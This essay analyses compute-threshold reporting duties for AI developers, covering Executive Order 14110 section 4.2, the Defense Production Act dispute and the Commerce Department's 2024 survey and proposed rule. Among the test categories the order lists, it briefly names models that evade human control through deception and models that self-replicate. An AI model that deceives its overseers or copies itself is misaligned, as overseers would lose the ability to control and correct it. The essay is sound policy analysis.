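# Safety test results in AI reporting duties triggered by training compute

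## What a compute-triggered report can ask for

Several governments have written laws or proposals that require AI developers to report to a public authority once a model's training passes a set amount of computing power. This amount is called a compute threshold and is usually measured in arithmetic operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26. The United States set the first one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union set another in its AI Act of 2024.

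The simplest compute-triggered report covers who is training a model, when, where and with how much compute, but not what the model can do. The 2023 order already went further by requiring the results of safety tests. A government that collects test results may come to expect good ones, and people disagree about whether a duty to report them is still only a reporting duty or has become safety regulation. "Mission creep" is a critic's term for this expansion. It implies that the duty started out smaller, which is worth checking.

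### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Most are floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers that can have a fractional part, so the usual unit is the FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second. A slow chip can perform as many operations as a fast one if it runs for long enough.

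For most large language models, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers that it picks in advance:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters (the learned numbers inside the model, also called weights) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four happen afterwards, when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameter. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act for large "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token.

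Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 in the American order. A developer selling this model in Europe would have to notify the Commission, but would not have had to report it to the US government under the order.

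The guidelines also give a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reach. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a share of 50%. At that rate, 3.6 × 10^25 operations take about 20 million chip-hours, or 16,000 chips running for about 53 days. Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. That margin is loose, but not enough to move this model across either threshold.

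It is harder to decide which compute to count than to measure it. There is no agreed standard, as Pistillo and colleagues note, and most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The AI Act uses a cumulative total that includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission excludes compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. A small model can therefore gain ability from a large one without the large model's training compute being added to its total.

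### Why regulators use it as a trigger

Much of the appeal of a compute trigger is that a company can estimate the figure before training begins, whereas it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Heim (2024) points out in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that companies plan runs costing millions of dollars with some care, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, while benchmark scores go out of date and developers can game them. Cutting compute to stay below the threshold generally makes the model worse. A cloud company can also confirm that a customer used a great deal of compute without seeing the model's design.

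Training compute may be getting harder for outsiders to verify. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models training runs spread across clusters that are each small enough to stay below a proposed reporting threshold for computing facilities. The developer must still count the operations in such a run, but the count is harder for anyone else to check.

A high enough threshold exempts universities and most startups because they can't afford the compute to reach it. Heim assumes a price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and calls that optimistic. At that price and 50% of peak speed, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million and 10^26 about $100 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same case on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

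It is now disputed whether a threshold of 10^25 operations still spares small developers. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal safety cutoff at that level. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times more, and Sacks said the cutoff could impose costs on smaller firms. Ten million dollars is within reach of a well-funded startup, so his concern is fair, but it is a reason to raise the compute threshold rather than abandon it.

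### The threshold as an initial filter

Training compute tracks a model's abilities only roughly, and its dangers more roughly still. The case for using it anyway depends on giving it a limited role. In a paper later in 2024, Heim and Leonie Koessler argue at length that a threshold should serve as an inexpensive initial filter to pick out the few models worth a closer look. They say that crossing it should prompt notification of the regulator, evaluations of the model and an assessment of its risks, but should not by itself determine which mitigations the developer must adopt.

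Under one proposal, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold notifies the regulator, takes a few precautions (such as guarding the weights against theft) and has the model tested. If the tests show capabilities above an agreed danger level, the regulator can require specific mitigations. If they show the model is safe enough, the developer can drop the precautions. The proposal cites similar arrangements in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create for society.

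Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also argue, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), that a compute figure should not determine whether a risk is acceptable. Heim and Koessler, however, are more comfortable attaching requirements directly to a compute threshold if it is so high that it affects only a few rich companies.

The notification is mainly meant to tell the government that a model at or beyond the current frontier is coming, early enough to look for problems and to act if the model turns out to pose serious risks to society. Before the 2023 order, only the companies knew the specifics of their largest training runs, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024). The scrutiny that follows the notification is meant to make developers put effort into finding out what they have built. A minimal notice informs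 the government but does nothing to prompt that effort. The filter argument therefore gives little support for limiting reports to facts about compute. Heim and Koessler accept using a threshold to prompt tests and letting the government see the results, but they object to going directly from an operation count to a required fix.

### Five kinds of content or consequence

Compute-triggered regimes differ mostly in how much of the following scale they cover.

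| Step | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute facts | Who is training a model, when, where and with how much compute | Number and type of chips, and their location |
| 2. Security measures | Physical and cyber protections for the training process and the weights | Defences against theft of the weights |
| 3. Evaluation results | What tests found about capabilities, dangers or safeguards | Findings of red-team testing, in which testers try to find dangerous capabilities, flaws or ways to misuse a model |
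| 4. Mitigations | What the developer has done to reduce the risks | Changes made in response to a red-team finding |
| 5. Power to order changes or block a model | What the government can do about it | An order to withdraw a model from the market |

The first step is easy for a company. Mulani and Whittlestone remark in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that the company already has the compute facts because it had to budget for the run. Evaluation results exist only if someone has run an evaluation, which takes skilled people and time and may turn up something unwelcome. The fifth step is not information. A law can include it while requiring very little of the rest, so a regime's highest step is a poor guide to how much the government learns.

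*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) sorts the material differently, under three headings: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. That layout is sensible for a reporting form, but it puts a model's training resources and its capabilities together under development and deployment, and the argument about minimal notices is over whether to separate those two.

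### Reporting, testing and safety duties

A reporting duty requires a developer to give the government certain information, whatever that information shows. It does not necessarily require the developer to do the work being reported. Executive Order 14110, for example, required companies to hand over the results of red-team tests on the models it covered, but did not require them to run any.

A testing duty requires a company to run evaluations, whether or not anyone outside the company sees the results. The AI Act imposes this duty on providers of general-purpose models it classes as posing "systemic risk".

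A safety duty goes further and requires the developer to reduce risk, or to meet a standard before training, using or releasing a model. The same Act also imposes a safety duty by requiring those providers to mitigate the risks they find. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duty to notify the Commission about such a model separately from the duty to take steps to make it safe and secure.

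In practice, one of these duties can have some of the same effects as another. Heim and Koessler think the American order pushed companies strongly towards testing and better security, because a firm with nothing to report would look irresponsible. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that a reporting duty could instead discourage testing, because a laboratory that expects to have to disclose bad results has a reason not to look for them. They suggested assurances about how the government could use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability. Both are plausible predictions, not measured effects. The second applies only where the developer is free not to test, and a testing duty removes that freedom.

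### Proposals before October 2023

The idea of monitoring or registering large training runs had circulated for months before the order, but its supporters disagreed on what governments should ask for.

Two early proposals stayed close to facts about compute. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (March 2023) set out a way to verify compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring compute. A developer would show that it had not carried out a forbidden run partly by accounting for the runs it had carried out. The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation suggested tracking the likely impact of large language models through the compute used to train them. In one sentence, which Mulani and Whittlestone quote, it raised the possibility of "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". This is about as close as the early proposals came to a minimal notice.

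In May 2023 OpenAI proposed a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing superintelligence, and Microsoft suggested that compute might be the best available way to define which models to regulate. As Pistillo and colleagues describe both proposals, the threshold would identify the models subject to further rules.

In mid-2023, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that laboratories send the UK government "training run reports", ideally at least a month before training and again a month before release. Each report would include facts about compute and a full account of the model's evaluations and their results. These evaluations would include tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and weapon design. The reports would have been among the most detailed in any early proposal, but laboratories would have had no legal duty to submit them.

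*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors, brought risk assessment into the discussion in July 2023. It proposed registration and reporting to give regulators visibility, alongside safety standards that included a risk assessment before a model's release. Test results and risk assessments were thus under discussion before any government had set a threshold. The 2023 proposals do not support the charge of "mission creep" if it means that officials later added safety tests to what everyone had understood as a bare notice of compute.

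In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed the most carefully limited scheme of summer 2023. Developers would confidentially disclose the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models to a government office. They would report only the capabilities they already knew about, and would not have to find out more. Hadfield and her coauthors said that registration need not bring any other substantive requirements for the time being. Yet they also wanted to make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and to remove developers from the registry if their disclosures were inadequate or deceptive. The government could therefore keep even a safe model off the market because of its paperwork. They presented the registry as a foundation for licensing, should policymakers later decide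 that some models or uses needed it.

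## Executive Order 14110: training plans, security measures and red-team results

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set out reporting duties for AI companies in section 4.2. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters, and to propose rules that would require American cloud companies to report on their foreign customers.

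| Provision | Who reports | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a)(i)(A) | Developers | Current and planned training, and the physical and cyber protections around it |
| 4.2(a)(i)(B) | Developers | Who owns and who holds the model weights, and how the company protects them |
| 4.2(a)(i)(C) | Developers | Results of red-team testing, and measures taken to meet safety objectives |
| 4.2(a)(ii) | Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large computing cluster | Its existence, location and total computing power |
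| 4.2(c) | US cloud providers | A foreign customer's identity and the existence of a large training run, plus anything the Secretary adds |

### The developer's report

Clause (A) covers "ongoing or planned" activities, and the duty applied even to companies that had only shown an intent to develop a covered model. The government could therefore learn of a training run before it began. The clause doesn't list the amount of compute as an item to report, though a company could hardly describe a planned run without it. It also lists the protections that keep the training process intact "against sophisticated threats". The concern is tampering, such as adding corrupted data to the training set.

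Clause (B) deals mainly with theft. It treats ownership and possession of the weights separately because a developer may own a model whose weights sit on a cloud company's servers. Stating who holds the weights is about as easy as stating who holds the chips. Describing how the weights are protected reveals more, because an official can judge from the description whether the defences are any good. However, the order set no minimum level of security, so a company with poor defences met its duty by describing them accurately.

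With the test results and mitigations in clause (C), the developer's report covered four of the five steps on the scale in the previous section. The missing step was the power to order changes or block a model. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported that the order did not impose consequences on businesses that failed to comply, and that a senior official said the White House had not considered pulling systems that were already public from the market. The order's own text contains no penalties, but it relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which carries criminal penalties for noncompliance, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes (Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). A company could face penalties for failing to report, but section 4.2 attached none to a bad test result.

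### The interim thresholds

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" mostly by what it could do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and work across many contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model with these capabilities met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

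Because nobody can apply that definition before a model exists, the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for the duty, and supplied figures to use in the meantime:

- more than 10^26 operations for models in general;
- more than 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with fast internal networking.

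The 10^26 threshold for models is a total number of operations, while the threshold for clusters is a speed, though CIO Dive gave both in operations "per second". At the peak speed the European Commission assumes for an H100, a cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second. Running at half its peak speed, that cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. A cluster of 16,000 H100s, also at half its peak, would take about 146 days. The owner of the smaller cluster would not have had to report it, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

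The senior official told reporters that the general threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and called it a forward-looking measure for the next generation of models. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. In its first months, the reporting duty could apply only to companies planning or training larger models, and those companies had plans and security measures to report before they had any test results.

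The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, which weakens one of the usual arguments for compute triggers. At the chip price Heim assumed, 10^23 operations cost about $100,000, which a well-funded university laboratory can afford. It is also unclear how the biological threshold fitted the definition, because many biological models have far fewer than ten billion parameters. The order applied the interim figures to "any model" above them, so the compute figure probably took priority.

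### The shorter notice for cloud providers

Section 4.2(c) required a nearly minimal notice from companies that rent out computing power when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The provider had to report, at a minimum, who the customer was and that the training run existed. If a foreign reseller sold the American provider's services to the customer, the reseller had to send the same facts to the provider, which would pass them to the Secretary.

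Until the Secretary set other criteria, a training run counted only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the 10^20 speed threshold. The cluster notice in 4.2(a)(ii) was just as brief and covered three facts about hardware and none about any model.

The short notice for cloud providers shows that the same officials could write one, but not that they considered a short notice for developers and rejected it. Much of the difference comes from the reporter's position. A developer has test results to hand over, while a cloud provider need not see the customer's model and so has none.

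The Federal Register text let the Secretary add "any additional information" to the items required in the cloud notice, with no limit on subject. If "mission creep" means a power to enlarge a report later, this is the clearest example in section 4.2, even though the cloud notice required the least information at the start. The developer's list had no such catch-all, although the Secretary could change which models it applied to. A separate paragraph asked for rules on verifying the identity of foreign resellers' customers, including their payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses.

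### Whether clause (C) required anyone to run tests

Clause (C) has two versions of the duty to report results, one for before federal testing guidance existed and one for after. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, had to produce the guidance within 270 days of the order's signing, by late July 2024.

Before the guidance, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

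- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

This version clearly did not require companies to test their models, so a company that had not tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. The list was also narrower than the order's own definition of a dangerous model, which included deception and covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

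The later version is harder to interpret. It covers "any developed dual-use foundation model's performance in relevant AI red-team testing" that follows NIST's guidance. In the interim wording, "any" modifies the tests, so the duty covers whatever tests exist, but here it modifies the model, which suggests that each finished model will have results. An agency wanting a larger role might have argued that a company could not report its model's performance in the tests without running them.

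The rest of the order makes that argument weak, and the better reading is that neither version required a test. Section 4.2 does not direct companies to test. Section 4.1 describes the guidance as a way "to enable" developers to carry out red-team tests, which suggests assistance. It would also have been strange for the President to compel testing only by implication, through the wording of a reporting clause.

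Some critics nonetheless describe the order as a testing mandate. Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student whose critique the Mercatus Center at George Mason University published just before the revocation, writes that section 4.2 "imposes AI model testing and reporting requirements" (Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*). Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, say that Biden used the DPA to require model testing. Both descriptions confuse a duty to report with a duty to test, an easy mistake if the reporting duty creates pressure to test.

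The interim wording let each company choose its own tests and report the results to the government, whereas the later wording would have covered only results from tests based on NIST guidance. Officials could then have compared results across companies, and NIST would have gained influence over how companies tested. The later duty might also have been easier to avoid, because a company that ignored the guidance and used its own methods could have said that it had no results "based on" the guidance.

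Guidance based on the order's definition of red-teaming could also have added bias tests to a report that initially covered weapons and hacking, because that definition includes the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". NIST published draft guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025, but had not finalized them when Trump revoked the order. The interim wording therefore seems to have applied for as long as the duty lasted.

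Clause (C) also required a description of measures the company had taken "to meet safety objectives", such as mitigations to improve performance on the tests. The order did not define the objectives or set a passing score, so a company that had found a problem and done nothing could have reported that. Still, the wording implies that a company with a poor result will try to improve it, which brings clause (C) closer than (A) or (B) to a rule about how developers should behave.

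### The July 2023 commitments and the charge of "mission creep"

The order already included a requirement to report test results when Biden signed it, so any expansion of reporting duties to cover results must have happened between earlier proposals and the order. The proposals from spring and summer 2023 already differed on whether developers should have to report results.

Clause (C) draws more directly on voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, and eight more companies joined in September. The signatories promised to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, invest in protecting unreleased weights, share information about risks with governments and each other, and publish reports on major new models that included their safety evaluations.

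The companies' commitments overlap closely with the order. Their list of red-teaming subjects included biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to affect physical systems, and models' ability to copy themselves. These correspond to the four subjects in the interim version of clause (C), and the commitment on weights corresponds to clause (B). Similar wording three months apart doesn't prove that one text came from the other, but borrowing is the most likely explanation.

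The commitments had no compute threshold. They applied to models more powerful than the leading ones of the day, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. This suggests that the order's drafters started with a list of safety information and added a compute figure to decide who had to supply it. The "mission creep" account reverses that sequence, with the compute notice coming first and safety results added later.

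The order turned the developers' promise to share information into a legal duty to report it, but it did not require them to run tests. This may explain why clause (C) refers to testing the company "has conducted". The largest developers had already said they would run these tests, so the drafters could expect results to exist. A company that had made no such promise could have trained a model above the threshold, run no tests, and sent the government a report with no test results.

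### The dispute over legal authority

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct private industry for national defence. Title I lets the President make companies put government contracts first. Title III provides for loans and purchases to expand the production of essential goods. Title VII contains general provisions, including one that lets the President obtain information from companies.

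Section 4.2 cites the Defense Production Act as a whole and aims to ensure the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Its legal basis was the information power in Title VII of the Act, which lets the President require reports and inspect records as he judges "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act. This power expressly covers studies of how well American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department later collected the developers' reports as a survey of the industrial base. Soon after the signing, Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described the order as using a 73-year-old national security law to oversee a booming industry.

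Mehra argues that the Act does not authorize the order's reporting requirements. Presidents have used it to obtain things that were scarce or urgently needed, such as rare earth minerals and ventilators, but AI was not in short supply. The order sought "abstract knowledge" instead of goods. In Mehra's view, the reports looked more useful for designing future regulation than for producing anything the military needed. Mehra accepts that the Act's power to collect information is broadly worded, but says it is tied to the Act's purposes and so cannot support a general inquiry into the risks of AI.

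Mehra cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear link between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute it relied on. Mehra also cites the "major questions doctrine", under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political significance.

The government's side has a good answer to some of these objections. The information power covers studies of industry's capabilities, and the government need not wait for a shortage to conduct one. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defence, as Mehra recounts. The definition covered military and atomic energy work in 1950, and Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Critical infrastructure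 is defined to include computer systems. A defence planner would want to know who can train the most capable models, where the chips are and whether a foreign power could steal the weights.

Mehra also describes the order's purposes too broadly. Mehra supports the claim that section 4.2 addressed "generic societal harms" with passages on labelling AI content, discrimination and lost jobs, but these come from the order's general statements of purpose and principles. Clause (C) covered biological weapons, hacking, influence on events and self-replication. Mehra has a better case against the later version of the clause, because the order's definition of red-teaming included discriminatory outputs.

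The major questions argument looks weak because the reporting duty applied to no product on the market when Biden signed the order. Section 4.2 required no waiting period or approval, though Mehra says compliance could have delayed new products. Mehra also acknowledges that figures for the cost of compliance were not readily available.

The objection that the reports would mainly inform future regulation is harder to dismiss. Facts about ownership, location and security fit naturally into an industry survey, but a description of how a company made its model less likely to help with weapons looks more like material for a safety regulator. The government could reply that the military can't rely on AI without knowing how it fails. That is a fair argument for reports on products the military might buy, but a less convincing one for reports on every large model. A minimal notice would have been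 easier to defend under the DPA than clause (C), but it would not have satisfied Mehra's complaint that the order demanded knowledge rather than goods, which also applies to facts about compute.

Mehra's own proposals complicate the objection to "regulation". One is an order, framed around foreign threats, that would require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI. These requirements amount to a testing duty and something close to a safety duty, whereas Biden's order did not require companies to evaluate or train anything. Mehra considers the proposed order lawful because it has a clearer connection to defence.

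No court ruled on section 4.2 before Trump revoked it, so the question stayed open.

### The precedent in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The argument arose again in 2026, in a dispute unrelated to reporting. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to force Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

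Rozenshtein set out the connection with Biden's order in an analysis published the next day. He thought the precedent helped both sides. After section 4.2, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. But Biden had used the information power in Title VII, while Hegseth appeared to be threatening to use Title I, which can force a company to accept and perform contracts. Applying the DPA to AI for one purpose does not make every demand under it lawful. Rozenshtein also pointed out that Republicans had called Biden's reporting duty overreach, and that Hegseth was now threatening something far more coercive.

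The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a national security and supply-chain risk, and the company sued. A judge blocked the designation in August 2026. Axios reported that the government was likely to appeal and that Anthropic was challenging a second designation, under a different statute, in another court. Those cases may not settle what the DPA allows, because the designations are based on other laws.

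In May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system for powerful new models, Ball and Frazier doubted that the DPA could support a compulsory one. They see the Act's information power as a way to examine companies' books and records for weak points in supply chains, and they conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model to the government "does not fit neatly" into the Act. Handing over a model for officials to test is a bigger demand than handing over existing results, so their argument is weaker against clause (C) than against the 2026 plan. It still suggests that a future administration would have trouble basing a testing duty on the same power.

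The legal basis is also temporary, because Congress has to keep renewing the DPA. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A few provisions never expire, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list the power to require information among them. A stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2, 2026 moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, according to its text in the Congressional Record (2026).

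A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The administration has continued to use the Act, turning to it in October to raise fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported. As of December 5, 2026, the Act's information power will expire in six days unless Congress acts.

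### The revocation

Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order, and the Republican platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Mehra, writing shortly before the inauguration, did not know whether Trump would repeal all or only part of the order, and suggested replacing section 4.2 with a narrower version aimed at foreign threats.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He revoked it along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda, describing the previous administration's practices as unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical, but gave no reason specific to AI. Three days later he signed a separate order on AI, in which he called the earlier policies barriers to American innovation and told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The White House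 said in an accompanying statement that Biden's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and would hold back private companies.

These reasons were about burden and ideology in general. Trump did not distinguish in either order between a duty to report compute and a duty to report test results, or say which cost companies more. The requirement to report computing clusters, which covered three facts about hardware, ended along with clause (C).

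## The Commerce Department's 2024 survey and proposed rule

Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce until January 28, 2024 to start requiring reports from AI developers. Two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls and surveys industries important to defence, sent out a mandatory survey. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required developers to report quarterly. The order listed what developers had to report in three short clauses, and BIS asked for more than the order required when it turned those clauses into questions.

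### The January 2024 survey

BIS surveys of industry usually cover matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and research, with a few extra questions that depend on the industry, according to the proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. BIS had sent the AI survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Answering was compulsory, although BIS called it a "pilot survey" in its press release for the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

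Three days after the survey went out, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had committed to a set of categories for their safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release, and that "companies need to meet that bar". The order set no such bar, but Buchanan evidently expected the reports to show that the systems were safe.

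In October 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that companies had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed (*Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, 2024). The announcement did not include the number of companies or any findings.

Companies had test results to report even though BIS wrote in the proposed rule that the order's threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The results therefore probably concerned models below the threshold or models that companies had not yet released. BIS surveyed companies rather than particular models, so a company planning a very large model may have answered with test results for its existing smaller ones.

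The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, commented on the proposed rule in October 2024 and suggested changes to the survey. Its complaints are the clearest indication of what BIS asked, because some of the questions can be inferred from the changes it wanted (SIIA, 2024).

BIS evidently collected scores on a set of general performance benchmarks, because SIIA warned that these were imperfect, that developers might game them, and that the field would move on to others. BIS also asked about tests for dangerous capabilities. SIIA wanted those questions to name the right unwanted behaviours, based on "threat models", which describe how a system could lead to harm.

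SIIA objected to how BIS had treated external evaluators, the outside specialists who test a company's models. It argued that these evaluators provide useful evidence but are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is suitable for deployment. BIS may have asked whether evaluators had made such a decision. SIIA also thought BIS should ask whether a company had the right mitigations in place "rather than focusing on the concept of a 'pause' in development or deployment".

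This evidence is indirect, because SIIA was paraphrasing questions it wanted BIS to change, and the originals may have been milder. Still, a question about what would make a company stop training a model would go beyond the order, which covered measures the company had already taken to meet safety objectives. Asking for benchmark scores is easier to justify, since industry surveys normally cover product quality.

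### An email, then a questionnaire

Under the proposed rule, a company would first have sent BIS an email. The duty applied every quarter to any American person or organization that was carrying out either of two activities, or planned to within six months:

- training any AI model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

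The email had to identify only these activities. BIS did not require the cluster's location or the exact amount of compute, so the email was very close to a minimal notice.

The order's definition of a cluster counted only machines in a single data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second. BIS's definition required faster networking but dropped the single-data-centre condition, so an owner could not have avoided the duty by splitting the machines between two buildings with a fast link. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

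After receiving the email, BIS would send the company questions, with no deadline for doing so. The company would then have 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to submit a revised version, and another 14 each time the revision fell short. If BIS asked for clarification, the company would have seven days to respond, though it could request an extension.

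The dates below apply to a firm that files on April 15, if BIS takes two weeks to send its questions and a week to respond to each set of answers.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 15 | The firm emails BIS about its plans up to October 15 |
| April 29 | BIS sends its questions |
| May 29 | The firm's answers are due |
| June 5 | BIS tells the firm that the answers are incomplete |
| June 19 | Revised answers are due |
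| June 26 | BIS asks for clarifications |
| July 3 | Clarifications are due |
| July 15 | The firm sends its next email, about its plans up to January 15 |

The firm has 12 days between the end of one round and the start of the next. If BIS had responded the same day at every stage, the exchange would have ended on June 5.

A training run can end before the firm's answers are due. If the firm began a run of 10^26 operations on April 15, on a cluster just large enough to qualify, the run would take 23 days and finish around May 8, three weeks before the deadline. The government's early warning would have come from the email, which covers the firm's plans for the next six months. BIS would have received most of the questionnaire's information during or after training, and test results on the finished model later still.

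A firm that decided on a new run just after April 15 could have completed it before telling BIS about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that companies report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week. This was partly so that they would have no incentive to start a risky run right after filing.

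The proposed rule's wording could also have let some test results go unreported. Suppose a company finished training a model in May, tested it in August, and had no other large run or cluster planned. On October 15 it could have affirmed to BIS that it had no "applicable activities", and after seven such affirmations in a row it could have stopped sending them. BIS would have sent its main questions only after a company notified it of activities, so it might never have received the August results.

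In the preamble, which explains the proposed rule, BIS described a wider duty for companies to keep reporting any changes to their earlier answers. It did not clearly include that duty in the operative text, which would have become law. The gap might have mattered little in practice because the largest developers train models almost continuously, but it was strange for a scheme that officials had promoted mainly as a way to collect safety test results.

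### The four topics

The proposed rule listed four topics that BIS's questions "must address, but may not be limited to". The first three came from the order's list: training activities, model weights and red-team results. The fourth was "other information" about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. BIS did not publish a questionnaire with the proposed rule.

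The fourth topic, "other information", was not in the order, but in the preamble BIS listed it among the four that section 4.2(a)(i) of the order "mandates". A few lines later, BIS referred to developers' "obligations 1–3", which suggests that someone added the fourth topic late and did not update the cross-reference. BIS could instead have based the topic on the Defense Production Act, which gives broad power to obtain information.

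The 2024 survey and proposed rule offer better evidence of "mission creep" than the order itself. BIS added a general category for safety, and the phrase "may not be limited to" would have let it ask about other topics too. It also planned to run the questionnaire under an existing approval for its industrial surveys. But the report BIS was expanding already covered safety as well as compute.

The four topics, which all concern models, also omitted the location and power of computing clusters, even though the order required owners to report both. BIS could have asked for this information anyway. MIRI suggested adding a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters.

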